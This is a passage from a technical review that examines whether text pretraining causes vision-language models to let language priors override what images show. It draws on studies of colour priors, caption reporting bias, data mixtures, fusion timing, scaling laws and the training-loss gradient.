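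| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

In both families, agreement with people kept rising with size while agreement with the phrase counts levelled off or fell, so the largest models did not just copy the most common word pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may draw on longer passages, or may have learned what a word like "most" implies. For example, a writer might call one particular banana green but would say that most bananas are yellow. If this is right, a language prior about an object depends on the wording that evokes it and is not one fixed number. A name alone can evoke a prior, as when a printed brand name made the models that Vo and colleagues tested count slightly worse.

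The comparison is mainly about the number of parameters, because models in one family usually learn from the same text. It does not show what more text would do to a model of fixed size, but it does show that a better language model can have a more accurate prior. Tests with counterfactual images can penalise a backbone for that accuracy. When Liu and colleagues asked RoBERTa for the usual colour of bananas, it ranked green highest. A vision-language model with that prior could ignore a picture of a green banana and still give the right colour, while one with a more accurate prior would be wrong if it ignored the picture.

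### Shapes, sizes and what captions leave out

Colour is an easy case, because writers mention it fairly often. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to shape, material, relative size and objects that appear together, using annotated photographs as the reference. BERT, a small text-only model, chose the right shape from twelve options only 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.0 per cent for material from eighteen options. The researchers suggest that writers rarely state shapes, and shape words were indeed scarcer in the Wikipedia sentences they searched. But when they optimised the prompt on training examples, BERT's score for shape rose to 76.1 per cent. Much of the original failure must therefore have come from the original prompt, although the examples may also have taught the model which shapes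 are common.

On relative size, BERT did about as well as Oscar, a related model trained on images and captions. For objects that appear together, Oscar's probabilities initially had a correlation of about 0.10 with the photographs and BERT's about 0.05, both low. Wikipedia's statistics were also sometimes odd. For example, the most frequent colour for a penguin was blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species.

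Training on images corrects some of this. In the same study, the most frequent colour in the photo annotations matched the human choice for 80.2 per cent of one-colour objects, compared with 35.5 per cent for Wikipedia. However, most images used to train vision-language models come with captions written by a person or another model, and captions have a reporting bias too. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched three training sets for words about counting, position, negation and time, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that in LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion image-text pairs, 1.7 per cent of captions actually express a count and 0.1 per cent a spatial relation. In LLaVA-1.5's training data, the figures are 6.0 and 4.7 per cent.

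People captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the original instructions of COCO, a widely used caption dataset, 23 captions included a count and 2 included a negation. When the instructions asked for both, along with position and time, the numbers rose to 39 and 52. The captioners had left out information they could have given because the original instructions didn't ask for it. More data of the same kind helped much less. Across 32 CLIP-type models, more training compute didn't improve performance on spatial relations and improved counting only slowly. These omissions matter for the failures described earlier because a model trained on few pictures paired with exact counts has a weak basis for correcting the count its language prior favors.

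A language backbone begins image training with a good knowledge of objects' properties but a much poorer grasp of what those properties look like. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) tested whether models' internal vectors predict properties of objects, such as that a rose is red and smells sweet. Encoders trained on images with text did only slightly better than text-only models, and encoders trained on images alone did about as well as the text-only ones. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) reports that vision-language models were no better than their text-only counterparts at distinguishing contrasting sensory words, and sometimes worse. But accuracy in that study was mostly between 50 and 70 per cent, and most models represented visual words less well than words for the other senses.

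### Changing the text and keeping the images fixed

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowledge from text helps once a model can see, which none of these studies does. It reports more than 100 controlled experiments, which took 500,000 GPU-hours. The team trained backbones with 340 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on zero to 100 billion tokens of text. They then connected each backbone to a frozen vision encoder using one million captioned images, and tuned it on 3.5 million instructions, about 1.5 million of them text only. Because this training was the same for every backbone, any difference between two models had to come from the backbone.

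They call the backbone's contribution a "visual prior", which is broader than a language prior as this report uses the term. It covers any knowledge or ability from text training that makes visual tasks easier. They measured it as accuracy on 16 benchmarks in four groups: general questions about pictures, questions that need scientific or mathematical knowledge, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting and judging depth.

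When all of the training text came from the web, larger models and more text both improved the average score. Scores on general and knowledge questions rose steadily with both, but scores on reading text and charts depended much more on model size than on the amount of training text. On vision-centric tasks, the small models stopped improving early as training text increased, while the largest ones kept improving.

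The kind of text also mattered. Han and colleagues trained 16 models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source such as law, biology or food. The best scores on vision-centric tasks, all above 42 per cent, came from models trained on reasoning-heavy text, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, or on text rich in visual description, such as writing on art and food. Web text gave the best results on general questions and on reading text and charts.

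To separate these influences, the team had another language model label short segments of a 300-billion-token collection as reasoning, visual description, both or neither. They then varied the share of each type while keeping the total at 30 billion tokens. Scores rose as the share of reasoning text grew to 75 per cent, and then levelled off. A small amount of visual description was useful, but adding more soon made little difference. When they varied both shares together, average accuracy across the benchmarks was as follows:

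| Share of reasoning text | 5% visual text | 10% visual text | 15% visual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| 55% | 30.9 | 31.7 | 32.2 |
| 60% | 31.9 | 32.4 | **32.7** |
| 65% | 32.0 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| 70% | 31.9 | 32.3 | 32.6 |
| 75% | 31.6 | 31.5 | 32.4 |
| 80% | 31.5 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| 85% | 31.2 | 31.6 | 31.8 |

The best mixture had 60 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual text. Raising the visual share to 30 per cent, with reasoning still at 60 per cent, lowered the score to 31.6. But the scores in the whole table span only two points, and the top two mixtures differ by a tenth of a point. All the experiments used a single random seed, so we can't tell how much of such a difference is chance. About 60 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual text is a reasonable description of a broad region in which the mixtures do well.

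Ordinary web text already contains enough visual description for the best mixture, with 26.9 per cent of it classed as visual by the same labels. A developer who starts from web text would reach that mixture mostly by adding code and mathematics.

Han and colleagues tested this advice on a larger scale by training two 7-billion-parameter backbones on one trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had worked best for language, which was half web text and a fifth literature. The other used less literature and web text and more code and mathematics. After image training, the second model averaged 38.64 per cent on visual tests and the first 37.32. The second also did slightly better on language tests.

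### Perception and reasoning

Han and colleagues argue that the benefit of text has two separate parts, a reasoning prior and a perception prior. Across 105 models of the same size, scores on general questions correlated with scores on reading text and charts (0.37), and knowledge scores correlated with vision-centric scores (0.33). Correlations between the two pairs were close to zero or slightly negative. The team treats the general and text-and-chart scores as a measure of perception, and the knowledge and vision-centric scores as a measure of reasoning.

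An experiment with three vision encoders supports the division between reasoning and perception. More reasoning text in pretraining improved reasoning-heavy tasks in nearly the same way with each encoder, while its effect on perception tasks varied. Perception also depended more on visual instruction tuning, as perception scores fell the most when the team removed tuning examples about perception. The part of perception that comes from text seems to require varied text. On a new test of identifying which object is present in a picture, the model trained on web text did best, with its largest lead on objects that filled less than 60 per cent of the image.

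The larger models' results fit this account poorly. If code and mathematics mainly improve visual reasoning, the second 7-billion-parameter model should have gained most on the reasoning-heavy tasks. It gained 2.7 points on general questions and 2.1 on text and charts, but only 0.7 on knowledge and 0.3 on vision-centric tasks. This evidence is weak because each mixture was run only once, and correlations of about 0.35 are not strong either. The division into perception and reasoning is a useful hypothesis, but the claim that reasoning text helps visual tasks in general has better support.

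There is also some doubt about how much the reasoning itself improves. The team asked models to explain their answers and had a language model judge the explanations. As the share of code reasoning in pretraining rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the average explanation became more than six times as long, but the proportion judged sound increased only from 4.5 to 9.5 per cent.

### What the accuracy scores leave open

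These experiments come close to testing the theory of text-induced errors, since the models differ in little besides their text training. But they measure accuracy on visual tasks, not how often a model gives the answer its prior supports when the image shows otherwise. They therefore show that text pretraining helps with visual questions, but not whether more text increases or reduces prior override.

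Average accuracy could easily hide a change in either direction, because the prior and the image agree in most pictures. Suppose they conflict in 2 per cent of a benchmark's questions. If more text raises accuracy by 2 points on the other 98 per cent and lowers it by 20 points on the conflicts, the overall score still rises by almost 1.6 points, more than the gain Han and colleagues found with their trillion-token models. A stronger prior can also raise a score by improving the model's guesses, and the team's scores rose when they added a round of tuning with the images withheld.

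One trillion tokens is a small fraction of the roughly 36 trillion used to train Qwen3-VL's backbone, so the experiments would have missed an effect that appears only with much more text. All of the models also use late fusion, so the results don't show what happens when a model trains on images from the start.

### When the image is not enough

For many real pictures, a model needs its expectations. Wu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *LanP*, built a benchmark around this point, with 170 images in which the object in question is hard to make out:

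- In 50 images the object is blurred, for example a moving train beside a platform.
- In 50 it is obscured by darkness, rain or similar conditions, such as cars on a wet road with only their brake lights clearly visible.
- In 40 something partly hides it, as when one horse stands in front of another.
- In 30 it is tiny, like a tennis ball that a player has just hit.

Each image comes with two questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, such as "Is there a tennis ball in the image?" and "Is there a ping-pong ball in the image?" A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so always saying yes scores zero. A small pale dot could be either kind of ball, but the racket and the court make a tennis ball far more likely.

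Wu and colleagues tested 25 models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 87.1 per cent, and all 25 scored above 50 per cent. Most did well with blur and bad weather but much worse with partly hidden objects, where GPT-4o scored 77.5 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo 45.0. One small model, Mini-InternVL 2B, scored 88.0 per cent with blur and bad weather but 20.0 with hidden objects. Many of the questions about hidden objects have a number as the answer, so weak counting may explain part of the gap.

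If an image shows five horse legs but only one body, a model can infer a second horse only if it knows that a horse has four legs. The same knowledge leads models to answer "four" wrongly when someone has edited a fifth leg onto a single horse. Removing that knowledge would make this error less likely, but the model could no longer infer the second horse in the first image.

Wu and colleagues conclude that many models' language priors are too weak, and that developers should look for a balance instead of simply reducing them. Their examples make a good case that knowledge is needed, but the scores do not establish that a stronger prior improves performance. They never measure the strength of any model's prior, but assume that a larger backbone has a stronger one. They point out that larger versions of a model usually score higher. LLaVA-1.5, for example, scored 56.5 per cent with 7 billion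 parameters and 70.6 per cent with 13 billion. But larger backbones are also better at many other things, which could also explain the higher scores. There are exceptions too. InternVL2 did worse with 2 billion parameters than with 1 billion, and Cambrian did worse with 13 billion than with 8 billion. The two versions in each of these pairs use backbones from different families, so size is a poor proxy for the strength of the prior.

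### Would a weaker prior be an improvement?

When the image contradicts the prior, a weaker prior helps. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured the strength of the prior by withholding the image, then checked which answer the model favoured with the image present. In ten of eleven open models, the answer supported by the image won more often when the prior was weaker. The effect seems to be causal, at least in three LLaVA-type models, because adding a phrase that weakened or strengthened the prior for the same picture shifted the decision as expected. But the effect is modest, since the strength of the prior and the clarity of the image together accounted for only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation between new cases. The analysis included only cases where the image and the prior conflicted, so it doesn't show how much a weaker prior would harm performance on ordinary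 pictures.

Suppose that one banana in 100 is green, and that a dim photograph indicates the right colour 95 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 bananas, a model with no prior follows the photograph and makes 500 errors. A model with the correct prior always answers "yellow", because evidence of 19 to 1 cannot outweigh odds of 99 to 1, and it makes only 100 errors, all on green bananas. On a test of only green bananas, the model with the prior would score zero and the model without it would score 95 per cent. Counterfactual benchmarks are tests of this kind, so a method that only weakens the prior can look like an improvement on them.

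When a photograph is sharp, a correct prior does no harm as long as the model gives full weight to the visual evidence. This makes the errors on VLMBias more worrying, since most of its pictures are clear enough for a person to count the parts.

In practice, it is difficult to remove a language prior without removing other information. Contrastive decoding, for instance, compares a model's output for the real image with its output for a degraded or missing one, and subtracts what the two have in common. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) points out that the two outputs can share some visual information, which the subtraction removes along with the prior.

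A model does not necessarily have to know less to rely less on its priors. On VLind-Bench, Lee and colleagues found that models with larger backbones relied less on priors, even though the colour results suggest that these models have more accurate expectations. VLMBias found the opposite trend in two model families, so size alone does not determine reliance. But knowledge and reliance can evidently vary separately, so a study of what causes priors to override the image has to measure both.

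## Whether training on text first causes the imbalance

Long and colleagues attribute over-reliance on language priors to the dominance of text pretraining. This explanation combines several possible causes, and an experiment has to separate them to show which one matters.

### Four possible causes

| Possible cause | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | The number of text tokens | Size of the model, image data, how images enter training |
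| Computing | The number of passes over the same text | The text itself, size of the model, image data |
| Size of the backbone | The number of parameters | Text, image data, vision encoder |
| Text before images | The point at which images enter training | Total text, total image data, size of the model |

Computing is the least likely of these to be a separate cause. Training a language model takes computing roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so developers mostly increase it by enlarging the model or adding text. Only repeated passes over the same text would separate the effect of computing from that of data, and none of the experiments below included them.

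Training order is the hardest factor to isolate. If images are introduced later and the total amounts of text and image data stay the same, images must make up a larger share of the remaining training data. Keeping that share constant requires giving the model that starts on images later either fewer images or a longer training run.

In each case, the outcome to measure is how often the prior overrides the image. Most of the experiments measured accuracy or loss instead.

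### More text with the same images

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong and colleagues at Meta, 2026) returns to the subject of *Learning to See Before Seeing*, with the same lead authors. Its models learn to write text, caption images and generate images within one network. In one experiment, the team fixed the visual training at 50 billion tokens and mixed in between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text from the start. They then tuned every model on the same visual instructions. Accuracy rose with each addition of text in all four groups of visual tasks, with the largest relative gains on questions that need knowledge and on reading text and charts.

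A second experiment kept the total at 1 trillion tokens, so more text meant fewer images. With 10 per cent text and 450 billion tokens of captioning data, the average visual score was 32.7. With 90 per cent text and 50 billion tokens of captioning data, it was 35.8. The best score, 38.1, came with 70 per cent text. If a large amount of text harms a model's use of images, the harm is too small to outweigh the benefits on these benchmarks.

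Two studies of late fusion extend the range of text pretraining to trillions of tokens. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of the open language model OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining and tuned each on LLaVA's visual instructions. The vision-language score kept improving with more text pretraining, up to 3 trillion tokens. But the models pretrained longest lost more of their text abilities during tuning. On PIQA, a text benchmark of physical common sense, the loss was so large that models with extra pretraining scored lower after tuning than models with less.

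These losses bear on whether long text training fixes a prior too firmly for a short period of tuning to change. When Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small language models, the models trained on more text lost more of their ability to predict text. Longer training therefore seems to make what a model has learned easier to disturb. This doesn't mean an image can overrule the prior more easily, because the disturbance may damage useful knowledge and leave common expectations in place.

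In *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) took versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the way through its training on 4.3 trillion tokens. They trained each version on 28 billion more tokens, of which 10 per cent were image captions, and then gave each the same visual instruction tuning. Vision scores rose with the amount of earlier text up to the 80 per cent point, or about 3.4 trillion tokens.

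The finished model did about 2 per cent worse than the one from the 80 per cent point. This matters because most late-fusion models start from a finished backbone. However, the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, had fallen almost to zero by the end of text pretraining. Keh and colleagues had to raise it again for the finished model, whereas the 80 per cent version continued on its existing schedule, and they acknowledge that this could explain the difference. The result is a good reason to add images before the learning rate gets that low, but it is weak evidence that the last fifth of the text was harmful.

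There is also little direct evidence that frequent statements in text produce strong priors. Vankadaru and DuTell tested this for colours by counting phrases in two large open text collections, Dolma and RedPajama. They decided in advance to count a correlation of at least 0.3 between the counts and the strength of a model's prior as support, but found correlations between 0.07 and 0.18. The backbones were not trained on exactly these collections, which may have weakened the relationship. Still, the amount of text about an object seems to be a poor predictor of how strongly a model expects its usual colour.

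### Adding images later

The experiments so far provide little evidence about training order. The Meta team tested it by training each model on 1 trillion tokens, of which the first 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion were text alone. The remaining tokens were half text and half images, with the image tokens split equally between captioning and image generation. The longer the text-only phase lasted, the worse the models did on general questions, reading text and charts, vision-centric tasks and image generation. The paper describes the decline as steep and consistent. Scores on text improved as the text-only phase got longer, but levelled off between 600 and 800 billion tokens.

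This design varies the amount of image data as well as the order. The model that began with images saw 500 billion image tokens, and the one that waited longest saw 100 billion. Fortunately, the mixture experiments in the same paper include five models with exactly the same totals and with images present from the start:

| Total text tokens | Total image tokens | Text-only phase in the timing experiment | Average visual score with images from the start |
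|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 500 billion | None | 37.0 |
| 600 billion | 400 billion | 200 billion | 36.6 |
| 700 billion | 300 billion | 400 billion | 38.1 |
| 800 billion | 200 billion | 600 billion | 37.0 |
| 900 billion | 100 billion | 800 billion | 35.8 |

When images were present throughout training, cutting them by four-fifths lowered the average by only 1.2 points, and most of the smaller cuts made no clear difference. Less image data is therefore unlikely to explain a steep decline on its own, so timing probably matters in this setup. Part of the effect may still come from the learning rate, if it was lower when images were added.

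The team also compared early and late fusion in larger models, each with 13.5 billion parameters (1.5 billion active per token) and trained on 2 trillion tokens. For the late model, the team introduced images after 60 per cent of training and packed them more densely into the remainder to keep the total number of images the same. The early model averaged 41.42 on visual tasks and the late one 40.66. The early model was ahead by 1.6 points on general questions, 1.9 on knowledge and 0.6 on vision-centric tasks, but behind by 1.1 on reading text and charts.

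A difference of less than one point, from one run of each model, is modest support for what the paper calls the "necessity" of early unification. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. Half of 2 trillion tokens is 1 trillion image tokens, but the last 40 per cent of the run covers only 800 billion tokens. Either the late model was trained on fewer images than the early one, or its last phase was longer than described.

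Another experiment suggests that separating the tasks is harmful whichever comes first. The team trained models on text, captioning and image generation in three separate stages, using all six possible orders and the same total amounts of data. None did as well on visual tasks as models trained on all three together, and repeating some of the earlier data in later stages helped only a little. Even the models that began with images fell short, so text coming first is probably not the particular problem. Forgetting, in which each new stage overwrites part of what the model learned in the last, explains the results more easily.

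### What "vision laziness" measures

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* attributes the poorer results of late fusion to "vision laziness", meaning that the parts of the network that process images do less work. To test this, the team took models trained on 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text and trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half text and half images. One series learned to caption images and another to generate them.

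Each layer of these models has separate feed-forward networks for text and image tokens. (A feed-forward network transforms the vector for each token individually, while attention moves information between tokens.) The image networks started from random weights in every model, so none had a head start. The team took four measurements:

- the size of the image networks' activations during training, averaged over 100,000 steps
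- the size of the vectors for the two special tokens that mark the beginning and end of an image
- the size of the image networks' output when the finished model captions or generates an image
- the share of attention that goes to the image, from the words of a caption in one series and from other parts of the image in the other.

All four fell as the text-only phase grew longer. The drop in attention was sharpest in the middle and later layers.

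Every model trained on the same amount of image data, so a shortage of images can't explain these trends. But the late models also trained on more text in total, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training on text first from the effect of training on more text. A model with 800 billion tokens of text mixed with the image data from the start might show the same pattern.

It is also unclear what the measurements mean for the model's answers. Smaller activations can carry just as much information, and a well-trained backbone may need less help from the image networks. The vectors for the special tokens may have shrunk simply because text-only training does not use them and weight decay, a routine procedure that pulls weights towards zero, kept reducing them. The attention result is the most relevant, since a model that draws less on the image has less evidence to set against its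 prior. Even so, a model may need only a little attention to the image to read a colour.

The paper concludes that late-fusion models rely more on language priors, but it does not check whether their wrong answers are the ones a prior would predict. Testing the same models on counterfactual images would have settled this. It is plausible that late fusion leads to vision laziness and that vision laziness lets language priors override the image, but there is evidence only for the first step.

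### A scaling law for early and late fusion

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, reached a different result by measuring loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as the amount of data. Their models have from 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, including a vision encoder trained beforehand. They learn from web text and image captions, and only predict text. For a model of fixed size, the law is

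loss = L₀ + A × D^(−α) ± B × ρ(R) × Φ

L₀ is a constant, and the second term is the part of the loss that shrinks as the model sees more useful data. A and α set how large that part is and how quickly it shrinks. D is the effective amount of data, which for the loss on captions is

D = caption tokens + 0.013 × text tokens

The figure 0.013 means that a thousand text tokens reduce caption loss about as much as 13 caption tokens. In the team's experiments on timing, about 32 billion text tokens added the equivalent of only 0.4 billion caption tokens to the 26 billion real ones. Captions help more with text than text does with captions, since each caption token reduces text loss as much as 0.44 of a text token.

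The low exchange rate depends on the kind of image data. For web pages with both pictures and prose, a text token was worth 1.34 native tokens, because most of their content is prose that any language model can learn to predict. Captions, by contrast, are short and stylistically unlike web text.

The near-zero rate also bears on the claim that text training makes it harder for a model to learn from images. Liew and colleagues compared models after the same number of caption steps. Models first trained on very different amounts of text had almost the same caption loss as a model trained on no text beforehand, so earlier text training did not noticeably speed up or slow down caption learning.

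The last term of the law describes how the model adapts to the mixture it is currently training on. It lowers the caption loss and raises the text loss, hence the plus-or-minus sign. R is the share of captions in the mixture after images enter, and

ρ(R) = kR / (kR + 1 − R)

so the effect grows from 0, when there are no captions, to 1, when there is nothing else. The constant k sets how strongly captions pull the model compared with text, and B is the maximum size of the effect. Φ rises from 0 towards 1 as the new phase of training continues:

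Φ = 1 − (1 + (kR + 1 − R) × S/τ)^(−β)

S is the number of steps since training began to include images, and τ and β control how quickly the effect builds up. The equation's form comes from chemistry, where it describes two substances competing for places on a surface.

With fixed totals of text and captions, D is the same whether the images come early or late, so only the last term can change the result. Suppose 45 per cent of the tokens are captions. In an early-fusion model, R is 0.45 throughout. With the latest possible fusion, the model trains on all its text first and then only on captions, so R is 1 during caption training. For the 300-million-parameter model, k is 1.95, B is about 0.50, and ρ is about 0.61 for early fusion and 1 for late fusion. Φ is about 0.98 for both. The last term then lowers caption loss by 0.30 with early fusion and 0.49 with late fusion, so the loss should be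 about 0.19 lower with late fusion. The measured difference was 0.16.

Late fusion's advantage in this law therefore comes from the high concentration of captions at the end of training. Learning text first neither helps nor hurts by itself. The same concentration of captions also makes the model forget how to predict ordinary text.

### Lower loss without better answers

For the timing experiment, Liew and colleagues trained models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters for around 56,000 steps each. To avoid visual instruction tuning, they turned benchmark questions into statements and checked whether the model gave the true statement a higher probability than the false ones. The table includes two of these benchmarks, MME and GQA. The number in brackets is the accuracy gain from including the image, in percentage points.

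| Model | Images enter | Caption loss | Text loss | MME accuracy (%) | GQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | At the start | 1.149 | 3.410 | 67.0 (+9.4) | 41.0 (+12.8) |
| 300 million | After 24,000 steps | 1.049 | 3.534 | 68.8 (+11.6) | 39.7 (+12.3) |
| 300 million | After 32,000 steps | 0.990 | 6.314 | 67.7 (+9.8) | 38.7 (+10.3) |
| 1 billion | At the start | 0.966 | 3.026 | 70.6 (+11.3) | 41.3 (+13.9) |
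| 1 billion | After 24,000 steps | 0.903 | 3.159 | 70.9 (+12.8) | 41.6 (+13.3) |
| 1 billion | After 32,000 steps | 0.871 | 5.854 | 68.4 (+10.9) | 42.1 (+13.2) |

The models that started on images latest trained only on captions in their last phase, which ruined their ability to predict ordinary text. Few developers would train a model this way, so the models that started on images after 24,000 steps are a more realistic example of late fusion. They kept most of their text ability and still had a lower caption loss than the models that started on images early.

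The difference in caption loss between the earliest and latest fusion shrank from 0.159 to 0.095 as the models grew. On average, the late-fusion model gave the correct next token of a caption about 17 per cent more probability at the smaller size and 10 per cent more at the larger. An early-fusion model would need about 39 billion extra caption tokens to match it at the smaller size and 23 billion at the larger.

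To account for model size, the team multiplied B for captions by N^(−0.5), where N is the number of parameters. Making a model four times larger should therefore halve late fusion's advantage, but the measured reduction between these two sizes was 40 per cent. If the law held at 8 billion parameters, well beyond the largest model in the study, the advantage would be less than 0.04. The harm to text performance did not shrink with size.

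The lower caption loss did not lead to better answers. Neither benchmark improved consistently with later fusion, and the small differences changed direction between model sizes. This is possibly because a model can lower its caption loss by learning how captions are worded, without getting better at interpreting the image. Liew and colleagues suggest that answering questions requires both language and vision, so improving one at the expense of the other may not help.

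Of the results in the two fusion papers, the numbers in brackets come closest to measuring visual grounding in answers. If late fusion made models ignore images, the image should have added less accuracy in the late models than in the early ones. On GQA, it added 0.7 points less in the larger model and 2.5 points less in the smaller one. On MME, the latest models' gain from the image was within half a point of the early models' gain, and the models that started after 24,000 steps gained more than the early ones. These results show no sign of a large loss of grounding in these small models, but the questions are ordinary ones, where the prior and the image usually agree.

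### How far the two papers conflict

The two papers measure different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether late fusion is good or bad for vision. Liew and colleagues report the loss on captions. The Meta team report accuracy on questions after instruction tuning. The only visual loss in their comparison of early and late fusion is for generating images, and it was higher with late fusion (0.269 compared with 0.261). A model could easily become better at predicting captions and worse at generating images.

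The training also differs. The Meta models learn to generate images as well as describe them, and they train on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, compared with about 56 billion for Liew and colleagues' models. The Meta models' images come from a stock-photo company's text-image pairs, while Liew and colleagues use web images with rewritten captions. Any of these differences could affect how much a model gains from images concentrated late in training.

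The papers' results on text agree once the amount of image data is similar. Perplexity is another measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The Meta team's late model had a perplexity of 12.25, compared with 11.97 for the early one, even though the late model's text-only phase alone was longer than all of the early model's text training. Neither paper found that late fusion generally improved answers to visual questions. Both recommend early fusion, although Liew and colleagues do so mainly to protect performance on text.

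The exchange rate of 0.013 is also compatible with the finding that more text improves every group of visual tasks. Text does little to help a model predict the wording of a caption, but answering a question about a chart or a chemical reaction takes vocabulary, facts and reasoning that captions rarely teach. The disagreement is over the narrower question of whether a highly trained language model learns less readily from images. The Meta team believe it does, while Liew and colleagues found that it learned captions at the usual rate. Measuring caption loss with and without the image in both sets of models would help resolve this, because only a model that uses the image should do much worse without it.

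*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) also compares "early" and "late" fusion, but uses the terms for different architectures. Its late-fusion models have a separate vision encoder and its early-fusion models do not. Early fusion did better at small sizes, and the two performed similarly at larger ones. Both kinds of model train on images from the start, so the comparison provides no evidence about the effect of training on text first.

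Early fusion does not remove the problem, since Vankadaru and DuTell found prior override in Fuyu and Emu3, which don't follow the usual late-fusion design.

### Override rates by backbone size

Model size is the only possible cause for which researchers have directly compared override rates. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 4,500 questions about unusual but possible scenes. Each model first answers every question without the image, and this answer is taken as its prior. The override rate is the share of questions on which the model keeps that answer after seeing the image, excluding questions where the prior is correct.

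Vankadaru and DuTell's results on images of strange scenes, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, allow a similar comparison. These are the override rates for the smallest and largest versions in each family:

| Test | Model family | Smallest version | Largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | InternVL3.5 | 51.5% (2B) | 30.0% (38B) |
| Ma and colleagues | InternVL3 | 62.8% (2B) | 37.0% (78B) |
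| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | 63.2% (3B) | 37.0% (72B) |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | 59.4% (2B) | 42.7% (8B) |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3.5 | 55.6% (2B) | 39.3% (27B) |
| Ma and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision | 72.1% (0.5B) | 59.5% (72B) |
| Vankadaru and DuTell | LLaVA-1.5 | 26.2% (7B) | 25.4% (13B) |
| Vankadaru and DuTell | InstructBLIP | 20.4% (7B) | 21.7% (13B) |
| Vankadaru and DuTell | Gemma 3 | 19.0% (4B) | 18.9% (27B) |

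Ma and colleagues write that following the prior "does not improve with scale", but their overall rates fall substantially as models get larger in all six families. Their statement is more accurate for some question categories, and the two largest InternVL3 models had almost the same rate. In Vankadaru and DuTell's test, model size made practically no difference.

The larger models may have a lower rate because they process images more accurately, not because they rely less on their priors. In Ma and colleagues' results, larger models made fewer errors, but between 81 and 95 per cent of each model's wrong answers matched its prior, with no consistent change as model size increased.

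The comparison within LLaVA-1.5 is the closest to a controlled test, because both versions use the same vision encoder and image data, and both backbones come from the Llama 2 family. Their override rates differ by less than one point. This small difference, the fall in VLind-Bench, and the rise in VLMBias do not support a general rule that larger backbones override the image more often.

No comparable measurements seem to exist for the length of text pretraining. Springer, Keh and the Meta team all trained suitable models but tested them for accuracy or internal activity. A researcher could take saved versions of an open language model from several points in its pretraining, bring each to the same final learning rate, and give them all the same training on images. The researcher could then measure the probability each model assigns to the expected answer from text alone, and how often it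 gives that answer when a clear image contradicts it. For models of around 1 billion parameters, questions about colours would work better than questions about the number of legs, since models that small may be unable to count.

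## How the training loss rewards prediction from text

A model may come to rely on its language prior before it trains on images or during that training. Visual instruction tuning and preference tuning both raise the probability of written answers, and a model can often achieve this by learning more about the text. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (Chen and Li, 2026) argues that this is the root cause of the reliance on the prior. It measures how much of a model's improvement remains when the image is withheld, and introduces two changes to the loss to limit that part. The changes reduce errors in several tests, but the measurements are weaker evidence about the cause than they first appear.

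### Two ways to lower the loss

The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and that logarithm splits into two terms:

log π(y|x,v) = log π(y|x) + log [π(y|x,v) / π(y|x)]

The first term measures how well the model predicts answer y from question x alone. The second measures how much adding the image v raises or lowers the probability of y. The split holds for any model because the two text-only terms cancel.

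Training can lower the loss by raising either the probability a model gives the correct word from text alone or the factor by which the image multiplies that probability. The loss depends only on the product of the two. Suppose two models each give "green" a probability of 0.60 when shown a green banana. Without the picture, the first gives it 0.30 and the second 0.06, so the image doubles the probability in the first model and multiplies it by ten in the second. Both models have a loss of 0.51.

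Over a whole dataset, though, a model can remove only part of the loss using text alone. Suppose the answers to questions about bananas are "yellow" 80 per cent of the time and "green" 20 per cent, and the pictures always show which. A model that starts by spreading its guesses evenly over ten colours has an average loss of 2.30. Learning the two frequencies lowers the loss to 0.50, the lowest it can reach without the pictures. That is almost four-fifths of the possible improvement, but the model has to use the pictures to remove the remaining 0.50.

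### What a well-predicted token teaches

The size of the gradient shows how strongly each token drives this learning. For every token k in its vocabulary, the model computes a score z_k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the correct token is y, the loss is

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct token's score is p_y − 1, so the gradient on that score has size 1 − p_y. For any other token k, the derivative is p_k. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the general form as p_k − Q_k, where Q is the distribution that the loss pushes the model towards.

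The connector and the vision encoder learn from this loss only through these derivatives. If the backbone already gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 based on the preceding words, the gradient on that token's score has a magnitude of only 0.05, so the connector and encoder learn little from it, even when the image shows the object clearly. If the probability is 0.05, the magnitude is 0.95, which is 19 times as large.

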